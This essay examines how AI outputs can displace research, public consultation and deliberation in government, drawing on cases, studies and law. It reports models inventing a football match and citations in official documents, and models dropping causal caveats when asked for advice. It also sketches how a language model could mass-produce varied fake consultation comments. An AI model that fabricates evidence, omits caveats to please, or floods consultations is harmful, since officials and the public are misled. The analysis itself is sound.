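Displacement occurs when an output replaces an activity it should support. Two questions help identify it: would the public body have carried out the activity without the output, and did the output supply what the activity would have?

Suppose the transport minister's staff planned to read the twenty best studies of lower speed limits, but instead asked a language model what the studies show. The model's answer has replaced their research. Even if it is right, the staff miss learning where each finding came from, whether the towns studied resembled their own, and how to reply when an opponent challenges the evidence. If the vote was the next morning and nobody would have read the studies anyway, the answer didn't replace any research, and a rough answer might be better than none.

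Outsiders can rarely answer the first question with confidence, because public bodies seldom record the work they decided not to do. Most of the cases that become public are ones where the output failed badly enough for someone to notice.

### Invented evidence in official advice

In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, barred Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from the club's match at Aston Villa the following month. West Midlands Police had supplied an intelligence report that mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. When MPs asked about it, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force did not use AI. In January 2026 Guildford corrected this and said that the reference to the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired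 within days.

The force seems to have relied on Copilot's answer instead of checking a fixture list, which would have quickly exposed the mistake. The mistake probably did not cause the ban, because the policing inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that the force had looked for material to support a decision it already favoured.

Newfoundland and Labrador's Education Accord, a ten-year plan for the province's schools, came out in August 2025. CBC News then reported that at least 15 of its references cited works that do not appear to exist. One cited a 2008 film that matched a made-up example in a university's guide to writing references. The education department acknowledged possible errors and said the online version would be corrected. Invented references are typical of language models, but they do not prove that a model wrote any of the plan or show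 which of its recommendations, if any, depended on them.

The evidence of AI use is firmer in Tromsø, Norway, where the municipality admitted it. In March 2025 the newspaper iTromsø examined a report supporting a proposed reorganisation of the city's schools, and only seven of its 18 listed sources turned out to exist.

Anyone can discover an invented match or book by searching for its name. A misreported finding from a real study is much harder to catch, because the reader has to open the study and understand it. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent the errors that are easiest to find. Models that search the web may invent fewer sources, but they can still misreport the ones they find.

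### Caveats that disappear from research summaries

A summary can misreport a study by stating its findings too broadly. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models. The models' summaries were almost five times as likely as human-written ones to generalise beyond the original research. For example, a summary might turn "Injuries fell in the three towns studied" into "lower limits reduce injuries". The models tested, which included GPT-4o and an early DeepSeek model, are now old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

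Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, found a related problem in newer models. Okumura gave four models six descriptions of companies that had adopted AI. In one, labour costs were 15% lower at companies that used AI, but those companies might also have differed in size or industry. None of the descriptions contained enough evidence to show that AI had caused the change.

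Okumura gave the model the same data with two different prompts. One told it to examine the data academically "from the perspective of causal relationships". The other asked for advice on a management decision, in a form suitable for a meeting. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific alternative explanation, such as a difference between the companies. In a separate run, after the model gave its advice, Okumura added one sentence asking it to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships. The table gives the share of cautious responses.

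| Model | Asked to examine the data | Asked for advice | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look because the prompt included an instruction to think about causes. The second column matters more because its prompts resemble what a busy official would type. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one description, whose prompt ended with "How should we judge this?" The other five prompts presupposed a course of action, for example with a question about how to explain it effectively, and only one of the 200 responses to them was cautious.

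The models could evidently detect the problem, because a one-sentence request usually restored the caveats. But an official has to know the caveats are missing to ask for them. A researcher who had read the studies would probably raise the problem unasked, although researchers also leave out caveats when a minister wants a clear answer.

Claude Opus 4.7, one of the four models tested, scored the responses. Okumura checked 50 of its scores by hand and agreed with 90%, but all 50 were for Claude's own responses. The descriptions concerned businesses, so the rates may differ for public policy.

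### Testing models on surprising policy results

Research is particularly valuable when it contradicts what people expect. In one study, daycare centres introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested whether models could predict the direction of 40 findings from economics and social science, some surprising and some not.

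Four models answered each question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 answers. They got 98.7% right when the question required a yes or no, but 69.3% when they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change. On the harder format, the models' scores for counter-intuitive cases were:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.5% |
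| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2% |

Choosing at random would give about 33%. GPT-5.2's score shows that not all language models have this weakness. Newer models are not always better, since Claude Opus 4.6 came out after GPT-5.2 but scored lower.

He argues that models struggle when a finding contradicts intuition. The evidence for this is that asking the models to reason step by step improved their scores by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases but only 13.8 points on the counter-intuitive ones. The overall scores don't support his claim, because accuracy on the harder format was 69% for counter-intuitive cases and 68.2% for obvious ones. Only eight counter-intuitive cases used that format, and researchers still dispute some of the findings, including one that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime.

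Accuracy varied more with the choice of prompt than in either of those comparisons. On the harder format, the model answered 72% of questions correctly when asked plainly and 93% when asked to reason step by step. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician, the kind of instruction an official might well try, lowered accuracy to 53%, mainly because it too often answered that there was no significant effect.

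The prompt most relevant to consensus outputs included a made-up "analyst consensus" that the policy had no effect, which cut accuracy to 34%, about the same as guessing. If an official pastes one model's summary into another model and asks for advice, a false claim of agreement in the summary could therefore make the advice wrong. GPT-5.2 must have been less affected, since its average of 94.3% across the five prompts requires a score of at least 71% on this one.

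Asking the same model ten times and taking the most common answer raised accuracy on the harder counter-intuitive cases only from 69% to 71.9%, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. An official who gets the same answer three times has therefore learned little about whether it is true.

### Guessing the reasons for a bill

A legislator might also ask a model why a bill's sponsors proposed it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, tested this on 15 Romanian bills. They gave six models a description of each bill's changes to the law and asked for the most likely explanatory memorandum, the document that sets out the sponsors' reasons. Another model then scored the 450 results from 1 to 5 for closeness to the real memorandum.

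GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6. Three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0. Bills that implemented EU directives or changed procedures were easiest, averaging 4.53 across the models, because their memoranda follow a familiar pattern. A bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution was among the hardest, at 3.93. For that bill, the models wrote plausible general reasons instead of the actual political ones.

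The gap of 0.6 points is modest, and the scores are hard to interpret because the scoring model never gave less than 3 and tended to favour longer texts. The models also had to guess the real reasons, whereas a legislator's assistant could give them the memorandum. Even a perfect match would show only that a model can reproduce a sponsor's arguments, not that the bill is a good idea.

Claude Haiku scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for getting the facts right, and its errors included invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu worry that competent structure and legal vocabulary discourage readers from checking such details, though they did not test this on legislative staff. The newer successors to all six models may know more about Romanian politics, but they still can't report a private bargain that nobody wrote down, which a phone call to the sponsor's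 office might reveal.

### What the law requires of a consultation

Consultation supplies information, as research does, but the people who respond may also have a legal right to have their arguments considered. In English law, this right rests largely on four principles from a 1985 case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*:

1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
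2. It must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in *Moseley* in 2014. Haringey council in London had consulted residents on cutting help with their council tax bills, but gave the impression that a shortfall in government funding made the cuts inevitable. It did not explain that it could have raised council tax, used its reserves or cut other services instead. The court ruled the consultation unlawful because residents could not respond properly without knowing about the alternatives.

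*Moseley* concerns what the public reads, so it is relevant to the use of AI before a consultation opens. If a model drafts the consultation paper and leaves out a realistic alternative, the body may already have broken the second principle, however carefully it reads the replies. An invented study in the paper could cause a similar problem, because people would be responding to evidence that does not exist.

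The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider relevant comments on most proposed rules and to explain the rules they adopt. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that an agency must also respond to significant comments. Agencies can ignore trivial comments and answer similar ones together.

One unanswered objection can be enough for a court to stop a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a federal plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state borders. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if it ended up covering fewer states, and the majority thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer.

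### Whether reading a summary is enough

Neither US nor English law requires a decision-maker to read every consultation response. The US Supreme Court accepted in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that subordinates may sift and analyse the evidence, as long as the decision-maker considers it. In England, the Court of Appeal ruled in a 2005 case brought by the National Association of Health Stores that ministers can rely on officials' briefings, but are not treated in law as knowing everything their officials know. The briefing must therefore contain whatever the minister is legally required to consider.

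These rulings concern summaries written by people. No published decision appears to have settled whether an AI summary satisfies either country's duty. The same reasoning would suggest that a minister may read an AI summary, but that the decision could be challenged in court if the summary leaves out something important.

In the speed-limit consultation, a tool that misses all five warnings about volunteer firefighters can still report support for the limit almost perfectly. But the main legal question is whether the minister considered the arguments, rather than how many people supported the limit. A summary that ranks themes by frequency is least reliable for arguments that only a few people raise, and those might matter most in court.

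Officials would also have to show how they reached their summary. If a court asked what happened to the firefighters' warning, staff using a tool like Consult could trace the label on each response, but staff who had pasted all the responses into a chatbot might have only the summary to show.

AI output can also replace consultation when officials must reply to public comments. A model can write a sensible answer to every comment after officials have made up their minds. Those answers might be better than the officials' own, but the comments would have had no chance to change the decision. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the US Department of Government Efficiency had developed an AI tool to help cut federal regulations and planned to use it to analyse public comments. An agency that used such a tool would still have to show that it had considered any significant objection.

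### What officials did before

A fair comparison requires knowing how carefully officials read responses without these tools. The UK's 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping had 27 boxes for written comments of up to 300 words each. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that officials read organisations' comments and sorted them into themes by hand. For individuals' comments, software grouped responses that used similar words. At least two officials then decided what each theme was by looking at the groups of words and a sample of quotations.

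People may therefore never have read most individuals' comments. In Scotland's trial of Consult, by contrast, reviewers checked the themes of every answer, so using the tool did not reduce reading compared with the vaping consultation. According to the BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers*, the government hopes Consult will save £20 million.

The displacement test can therefore give opposite results for the same tool, depending on what the department did before. A department loses something if it used to read every response and now reads only the output, but one that used to read a sample, or paid a contractor to do so, may gain a fuller account of the responses. It will lose that benefit if it later treats the checks as an unnecessary cost.

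Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), a blog post by a consultation specialist, points out that AI can improve the analysis of what respondents said but can't make them more typical of the people a decision affects. The post also describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool that transcribes small-group discussions and identifies themes while the participants are still in the room. Participants can then correct its account of what they said, which people who send in a written response normally cannot do.

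The same specialist has more doubts about using these methods for difficult final decisions, when people with very specific interests need a chance to take part. A representative group of residents could easily include no volunteer firefighters, and the delay would then be missing from even an accurate transcript.

### The 90,835 fraudulent vaping responses

Some responses do not come from people. The vaping consultation received 118,756 responses, and the Department of Health and Social Care judged 90,835 of them (76%) fraudulent. Almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Maani and Gilmore examined the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control*, and the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes their study.

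*UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the study, reports that 81.3% of responses would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if the department had counted them all. Among the 27,921 responses it accepted, 79.6% supported the restrictions. The department removed the fraudulent responses before its analysis, and a ban on disposable vapes later became law.

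Press reports often described these bots as AI. For example, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reported that AI bots had created the fraudulent responses. Neither the department's report nor Bot Mutiny's description of the study identifies the technology. Every fraudulent response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, and all but two answered just three questions. A simple program could have produced these answers without a language model.

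The department said some responses contained data that did not fit the path a person filling in the form would follow. Many were duplicates, sent rapidly from a small number of internet addresses. Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification because the department withheld the technical data when they made a freedom of information request. They also could not tell who was responsible. They thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and noted the tobacco industry's history of mass submissions, but this is not evidence that a tobacco company was behind it.

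Their study appears to be the first to document automated interference on this scale in a public health consultation, but other kinds of consultation had received fake submissions before. In 2021, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 US proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake.

### Fake responses with written comments

The vaping bots would have distorted the percentages but not a summary of themes, because they left the comment boxes blank. A careful operator could use a language model to fill in those boxes with thousands of different comments, follow the form's normal path, and send the responses slowly from many addresses. Removing duplicates would then achieve little. Maani told the Guardian that future campaigns may become harder to catch, and that we don't know about the ones we can't catch.

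Fake comments can also hide real ones. Suppose the speed-limit consultation receives 6,500 fake responses in addition to its 2,000 real ones, about the same ratio as in the vaping consultation. A random sample of 200 would miss all five firefighter warnings about 89% of the time, compared with 59% without the fakes. This would happen even if the fakes were evenly split for and against the limit and left the overall result unchanged.

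AI output may already have replaced some of the public's responses in an EU consultation. According to Eunews' *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (2026), press reports alleged that AI had generated one in three responses to the European Commission's consultation on stricter tobacco laws. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation*, from the anti-tobacco group behind Génération Sans Tabac, presents Philip Morris's responsibility as fact, but the company denies it.

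Even if the figure is right, text written by AI is not necessarily fraudulent. A shopkeeper with poor English might use a chatbot to explain a real concern about the proposed law. That differs from one person sending a thousand comments under invented names, although an AI detector might flag both. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory agency, similarly distinguished between mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments submitted under someone else's name.

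Real people can also take part in a campaign for reasons officials can't see. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions government told* (2024) concerns an Irish consultation on vaping that received 15,821 responses. The health department wanted only residents' views, but it took people's word that they lived in Ireland and collected no identifying information. It said it therefore could not identify any response as fraudulent.

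Asking for identification would help keep bots out, but it might deter people with good reason to stay anonymous. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the Guardian that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

Officials may also need, for legal reasons, to know where a view came from. Under a World Health Organization treaty, the UK must protect its health policy from the tobacco industry's interests. The vaping consultation therefore asked all respondents about links to the industry, and 307 responses disclosed them. The government summarised these respondents' views but did not consider them when setting policy. If a model had merged their comments with everyone else's, the government could not have excluded them.

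### Automated letters to members of parliament

Members of parliament receive the same kinds of mass message outside formal consultations. *The Slop Gap* (Davey, 2026) draws on 18 months in an MP's office at Westminster. Many campaign emails took constituents less than a minute to send, but the office spent hours answering them, even with a bulk reply. In a 2026 survey, MPs' staff estimated that they were receiving twice as many emails as a year earlier, and 64% were struggling to meet the demands of the job. One staff member thought that half the emails to their office contained AI-generated text.

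Davey argues that the public should accept AI replies to mass campaigns so that staff can attend to people who need help. The displacement test partly supports this, because a model that drafts a standard letter replaces very little if the office would have sent everyone the same letter anyway. The risk is in the sorting that comes first. A constituent facing eviction might paste a campaign's text into an email and add two sentences about their own case at the end. A tired staff member could miss those sentences as easily as a model could, but that mistake would affect one email, while a badly designed filter could miss every such email.

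### Simulated respondents

A public body could go further and ask a model to answer as if it were a thousand different residents. Nobody appears to have documented a government using simulated respondents in place of a formal consultation, but researchers have tested them as a replacement for opinion surveys. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from a US election survey while posing as people with particular characteristics. On average, its answers were close to the real ones, but they varied less from person to person than real people's did. They also changed when the researchers altered the prompt slightly or repeated the exercise a few months later. Newer models may be more accurate.

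Simulated respondents could not replace consultation even if they were more accurate. A model can estimate how many residents would support a lower speed limit, but it can't reveal that most of a town's volunteer firefighters have just moved to an estate across the river unless someone has supplied that information. The law also gives actual people a chance to influence the decision, which predicting their answers does not provide.

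A ministry could reasonably use simulated residents to find confusing questions before a consultation opens. It might otherwise have tested the questions on a few colleagues or not at all.

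## When the output replaces deliberation

Consultation brings views to the people who decide, who are then supposed to deliberate. An output can replace that step too. If a council's transport committee receives a machine-written group statement on the speed limit and adopts it without discussion, the members have voted but not exchanged reasons.

The case against doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

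1. Deliberation changes people's preferences and tests their reasons.
2. People who deliberate answer to one another.
3. A generated agreement involves neither of these things.
4. A generated agreement therefore lacks part of what gives a collective decision its authority.

Authority here means the reason that a member who lost the vote, or a resident who dislikes the result, has for accepting it. This is different from legal power, since an elected committee can make a binding decision without any discussion. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) explains the theory behind the argument, which is that legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning that leads to a decision, not merely from adding up preferences.

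### Whether debate changes minds

Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from forums of ordinary citizens. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) matched transcripts with surveys for 617 people in 116 discussion groups and used a language model to help classify 6,232 statements. The support people expressed in discussion predicted how their group's opinion moved afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were new. This fits the idea that discussion favours good reasons, although groups already leaning one way may have justified that side better.

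It is harder to say whether AI output replaces deliberation in legislatures. Members often vote as their party tells them, trade support for one clause against another, and read out prepared speeches, some now written by AI. If nobody listens to a debate with an open mind, there is little deliberation for a generated text to replace.

That is a fair description of many debates in a full chamber. It fits committee work less well, where a question can expose a weak claim even if nobody admits to being persuaded, and where members who bargain have to find out what the others want and why. By the displacement test, a committee loses little by approving the machine's draft if it would have approved any draft in five minutes, but it loses the benefit of questioning if its members would otherwise have challenged the draft.

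People may also be able to change their minds without talking to one another. *DeliberationBench* (2026) reports an experiment with 4,088 Americans, six language models and 65 policy proposals. It compares the models' influence on opinions with the opinion changes in four earlier Deliberative Polls, in which people discuss an issue in small groups after reading balanced briefing materials. The two were positively associated, so a conversation with a model may produce some of the same changes as a conversation with other citizens. But an association across proposals does not make the two processes equivalent. Six of the twelve topics concerned AI chatbots, so the experiment needed a control group to separate the effect of discussing a proposal from that of using a chatbot.

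### Whether members answer to one another

If a councillor says a lower speed limit won't delay the volunteer firefighters, colleagues can ask for the evidence and, if the claim proves false, remember it at the next vote. A language model can make the same claim, but it has no seat on the council and no reputation there to lose. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), a paper on how AI should support democratic deliberation, follows theorists who hold that legitimacy requires this kind of mutual justification among free and equal citizens.

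One objection is that elected members answer mainly to their parties and voters. Another is that answering to colleagues can make a discussion worse. Tessler and colleagues point out that some people dominate open discussion, some adopt extreme positions to pull the result their way, and some say only what seems socially acceptable. A junior councillor might tell a machine in private something they wouldn't say in front of the committee chair.

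These drawbacks of face-to-face debate are real and explain why a private stage can be useful, but they are not evidence that it provides the same accountability. A councillor whose objection is missing from the final text can complain to the machine, but still doesn't learn which colleagues rejected it or why.

### What a generated agreement leaves out

The third premise, taken literally, is too strong for the Habermas Machine. Participants write down their reasons, read a statement that draws on other people's reasons, criticise it and sometimes change their position. After 66.6% of rounds, participants said the final group statement best expressed their current view, compared with 33.3% for their own original opinion.

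Tessler and colleagues also found that the more strongly people endorsed the final statement, the more their later position reflected what others in the group had initially thought. People who saw a larger share of majority-leaning statements did not tend to shift further towards the majority, so the content of the statements seems to have mattered more than repetition. People can evidently pass reasons to each other through a machine without ever replying to each other.

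The premise is much stronger when a model writes an agreement from a database of past opinions, or when a committee adopts a statement that other people produced, because the members haven't contributed even a paragraph.

Another objection to the conclusion is that people can agree to a procedure in advance. Two neighbours who accept an arbitrator have a reason to respect the ruling even if they never discuss it with each other. Similarly, an assembly could debate whether to use a machine, settle the rules and then accept the machine's text. This would give the text some authority, provided members understood what they were agreeing to and could withdraw.

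Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants' trust in the Habermas Machine may come from misunderstanding design choices such as its ranking method, according to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*. People who think there is only one neutral way to combine their views have not really consented to the method the designers chose.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They judged the idea without seeing any AI output, so good experiences might change their minds.

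### A machine that predicts a month of debate

Imagine a machine that can predict, word for word, the text an assembly would adopt after a month of debate. It prints the text on the first morning. The members have to decide whether to adopt it immediately.

The AI's text is by assumption exactly what the participants would have written, so the usual worry about errors does not apply. Deliberation can also delay benefits. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates helped reform the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Medical practitioners and patient groups widely praised the result, but the process took 20 years. If a machine had produced the same rules in the first year, patients could have benefited from them nearly two decades sooner.

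The members would still lose something by voting on the first day. Without the month of debate that would have shaped their views, a majority might have to vote for a text it opposes. They wouldn't know why the text exempts through roads, so they would find it hard to explain the exemption to residents or revise it when a bypass opens. Members who would have lost the debate would also have had no chance to make their case.

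A better machine could also print the transcript of the month's debate. Members could read it in a few days and recover much of the understanding, and many of them might find it persuasive. But nobody in the assembly has yet offered or accepted the reasons in it. If the transcript shows a member conceding the point about bus timetables in the third week, the real member has conceded nothing and may refuse to be bound by it.

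How much it matters that an AI output replaces deliberation depends on the decision. Delaying a minor correction to a road order by a month seems hard to justify just so that members work through the reasons themselves. But people who could lose their homes because of a law can reasonably expect their representatives to have worked through the reasons for it.

The example also ignores the difficulty of checking a real machine's predictions. The only sure way to find out what an assembly would adopt after a month of debate is to let it debate for a month. Researchers could test the machine on past debates, but if the assembly then stopped debating, they would have no new results to check whether the predictions were still right.

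A modest version of this idea already exists. *Habermolt* cites work by Jarrett and colleagues, who define "digital representation" as an AI agent reaching the same collective outcome that its human would have. The imaginary machine would meet this standard perfectly despite the losses just described, because the standard concerns only the outcome.

On the Habermolt platform, an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of their views and can then join deliberations while the user is away. It writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. Users can edit everything afterwards, and a weekly email highlights the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

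The agents are still far from reproducing their users' separate judgments. The researchers scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model was filling gaps in its information about people with its own default responses. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive.

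A speech published by the transcript archive SayIt compares delegating deliberation to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The comparison suits a citizens' assembly, where learning is part of the purpose. It is less convincing for a committee settling a bus timetable, because the decision usually matters more than what members learn by making it.

### Eleven members and one summary

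A separate argument for keeping several minds at work concerns accuracy. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose eleven committee members vote on a factual yes-or-no question, such as whether a lower limit would reduce injuries. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six members are:

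P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k = 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. The probability that the majority is right is about 75%. If all eleven instead follow one summary that is right 60% of the time, the committee is also right only 60% of the time.

The gain shrinks quickly even if only some members follow the summary. The table shows the chance that the majority is right when the rest still judge independently.

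| Members following the summary | Summary right 60% of the time | Summary right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 89% |
| 5 | 62% | 90% |
| 6 or more | 60% | 90% |

If five of the eleven committee members follow the summary, it needs only one more vote to win, and at least one of the other six will nearly always agree with it. So even when most members think for themselves, they add very little to the decision.

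The vote can also look more convincing than it is. When eleven members of this kind vote unanimously, they are right about 99% of the time if they judged independently, but 60% of the time if they all followed the summary. Enríquez and colleagues describe this mistake as correlation neglect, in which people treat related sources as independent and become overconfident. Consulting several language models may not solve the problem, since their errors overlap.

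The last column of the table shows the limits of the argument. A summary that is right 90% of the time beats eleven members voting independently by about 15 percentage points. Adding their votes to the summary would barely improve on it. If they counted the summary as six extra votes, which is as good as any weighting, they would be right 90.7% of the time. The argument from accuracy therefore favours following a summary if it can be shown to be sufficiently accurate.

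Real members are never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and hear from the same party staff, and debate makes them less so. Condorcet's calculation gives eleven people who never meet a better chance of being right than eleven who defer to one persuasive speaker. Debate improves accuracy only if members learn enough from it to offset the loss of independence. If debate raised each member's accuracy from 60% to 70% and left their judgments independent, a majority of the eleven would be right 92% of the time. If each member were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 25% of the time, less often than a single member.

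Many political questions have no such score. Whether a lower limit would reduce injuries has a right answer, even if nobody knows it, but a member can't be "right 60% of the time" about how many minutes of bus delay are worth accepting to prevent one injury. The calculation doesn't apply to that question, though the argument about members giving one another reasons still does.

### Palomo Hernández's critique of the Habermas Machine

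*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) applies the argument from deliberation to an actual system, the Habermas Machine, and makes three main objections to it.

The first is that its designers made agreement the goal. The procedure always ends with a winning statement, so the group cannot finish by concluding that its positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández argues that democratic deliberation can succeed without agreement if it improves how people form opinions and gives the public a real say.

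The second is that people write their opinions and judge the machine's statements in private. Political parties, unions and campaign groups, which normally connect a small discussion to the wider public, have no role.

The third objection is that participants never exchange arguments. They can't defend their views to each other or ask others to justify theirs. If someone changes position, Palomo Hernández attributes this to the machine's prediction of what people will find acceptable, not to an argument between equals.

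The article also argues that the machine's name rests on a misreading of Habermas. He wants people to be open to agreement when they enter a discussion, but in 2022 he described consensus itself as "unattainable". On the article's reading of him, participants must be able to challenge anything, including the procedure, and every result must stay open to further argument.

In the experiments, a language model wrote the discussion questions from the designers' examples, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects to the designers' control over the agenda but accepts that a public body could use the machine on questions its participants had chosen.

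Some of the critique is weaker than it looks. The objection that the machine simply maximises average satisfaction fits the 2022 version better than the later one, which works with rankings. Palomo Hernández also acknowledges relying on published descriptions, since the machine had been used only in its designers' own tests. He cautions that many of the criticisms apply to other organised forums, such as citizens' assemblies. Participants could criticise and reject the machine's drafts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it imposes a potential agreement. The lack of direct argument is a stronger objection, because it describes a limit on what participants could do.

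### The reply from the machine's researchers

In their Knight Institute essay, Tessler and colleagues define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't deeply believe it. A group statement could therefore record where members agree and disagree, and set an agenda for the next discussion. People might also accept a result because the process was fair, even if they dislike its content.

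This answers part of the objection to agreement as a goal. A statement such as "we agree on limits near schools but not on main roads" would preserve a real disagreement. But the machine still chooses the statement it predicts people will rank highest, so it will report a disagreement clearly only if participants prefer that to a vaguer statement that everybody can read their own way.

Tessler and colleagues reply that people may speak more honestly in private, when nobody can judge them. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. The researchers concede that private mediation gives people little chance to build trust and empathy. They say it is unclear whether a group needs trust and empathy to write a good proposal, but warn that a policy may fail if the people who must carry it out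 don't trust one another.

Their broadest reply is that the machine's text is a proposal for people to criticise, refine, approve or reject, and should not become binding policy on its own. They also argue that the realistic alternative, even an excellent discussion among 50 people, gives no voice to the thousands of others affected by its result. Landemore examines the same conflict between good deliberation and mass participation in *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, and is willing to give up the ideal of one discussion among everyone to include more people.

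These replies support using the machine to produce a first draft. They offer much less support to a committee that adopts the draft because it is already labelled "common ground". The researchers ask whether people would still take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the result. A participant who expected the machine to compromise could exaggerate their position to pull the statement towards it.

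### The value of lasting disagreement

Some theorists object to treating agreement as the natural end of politics, however well people reach it. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe regards conflict between opponents as a permanent part of democracy. Palomo Hernández cites Mouffe and Hannah Arendt for the view that conflict is unavoidable, and follows Patchen Markell in arguing that Habermas's theory also needs people who keep contesting decisions.

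*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together on their own terms. It also reports a warning by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that technical fixes can take the politics out of public participation.

If a committee adopts a lower speed limit by six votes to five, the five remain a visible opposition. They can explain what they would have done, collect evidence on bus delays and try to reverse the decision after the next election. If the committee adopts the same limit through a consensus statement, a resident who complains about the buses seems to be reopening a matter that everyone has settled.

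People also need decisions they can rely on, and a council can't redesign its road signs every month. Permanent conflict tends to favour those with the time and money to keep fighting. Mouffe's argument still allows a council to decide by vote, since a vote settles what will happen without implying that everyone agrees. But the argument is a reason to be suspicious of a text that presents a narrow decision as a shared conviction.

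### Experiments with live discussion

No published experiment appears to have compared the Habermas Machine with a live discussion of the same questions. Tessler and colleagues report that opinions did not converge when people "directly exchanged views, unmediated", but the people in that comparison read and rated one another's written opinions and could not reply. Sharoff's chapter calls these exchanges "unmediated discussions", which makes it sound as if the machine outperformed conversation.

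Experiments with real conversation give a more favourable picture. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured how much the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group narrowed during a policy discussion. The gap narrowed by 0.56 points among people who had prepared with AI-guided reflection, and by 0.45 and 0.37 points in the two conditions with other kinds of preparation. The AI preparation therefore seems to have helped discussion bring people closer together. Overall opinion change from start to finish did not differ between the conditions, so there was no sign that the AI had steered people towards a particular view.

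The Finnish Citizens' Parliament was closer to the work of a legislature. Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* describes it as the first test of whether citizens' deliberation could support the Finnish parliament's review of citizens' initiatives. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund randomly assigned participants to meet in person, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. Groups of about ten discussed drug policy and fuel prices and could question experts.

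People learned and changed their opinions in all three settings, and opinions became less polarised. The type of meeting made little difference to the outcome. This is good evidence that software can moderate a discussion at lower cost, but not that it can replace the discussion, because the participants still argued with one another.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports that disputes ended without a settlement in 47.3% of cases with an AI mediator, 54.3% without a mediator and 58.0% with a human one. A dispute over a sale resembles the bargaining that legislators do over amendments, so the result may be relevant to that bargaining. It is less relevant to public deliberation, because two parties can settle on terms that suit them both but harm someone who took no part in the talks.

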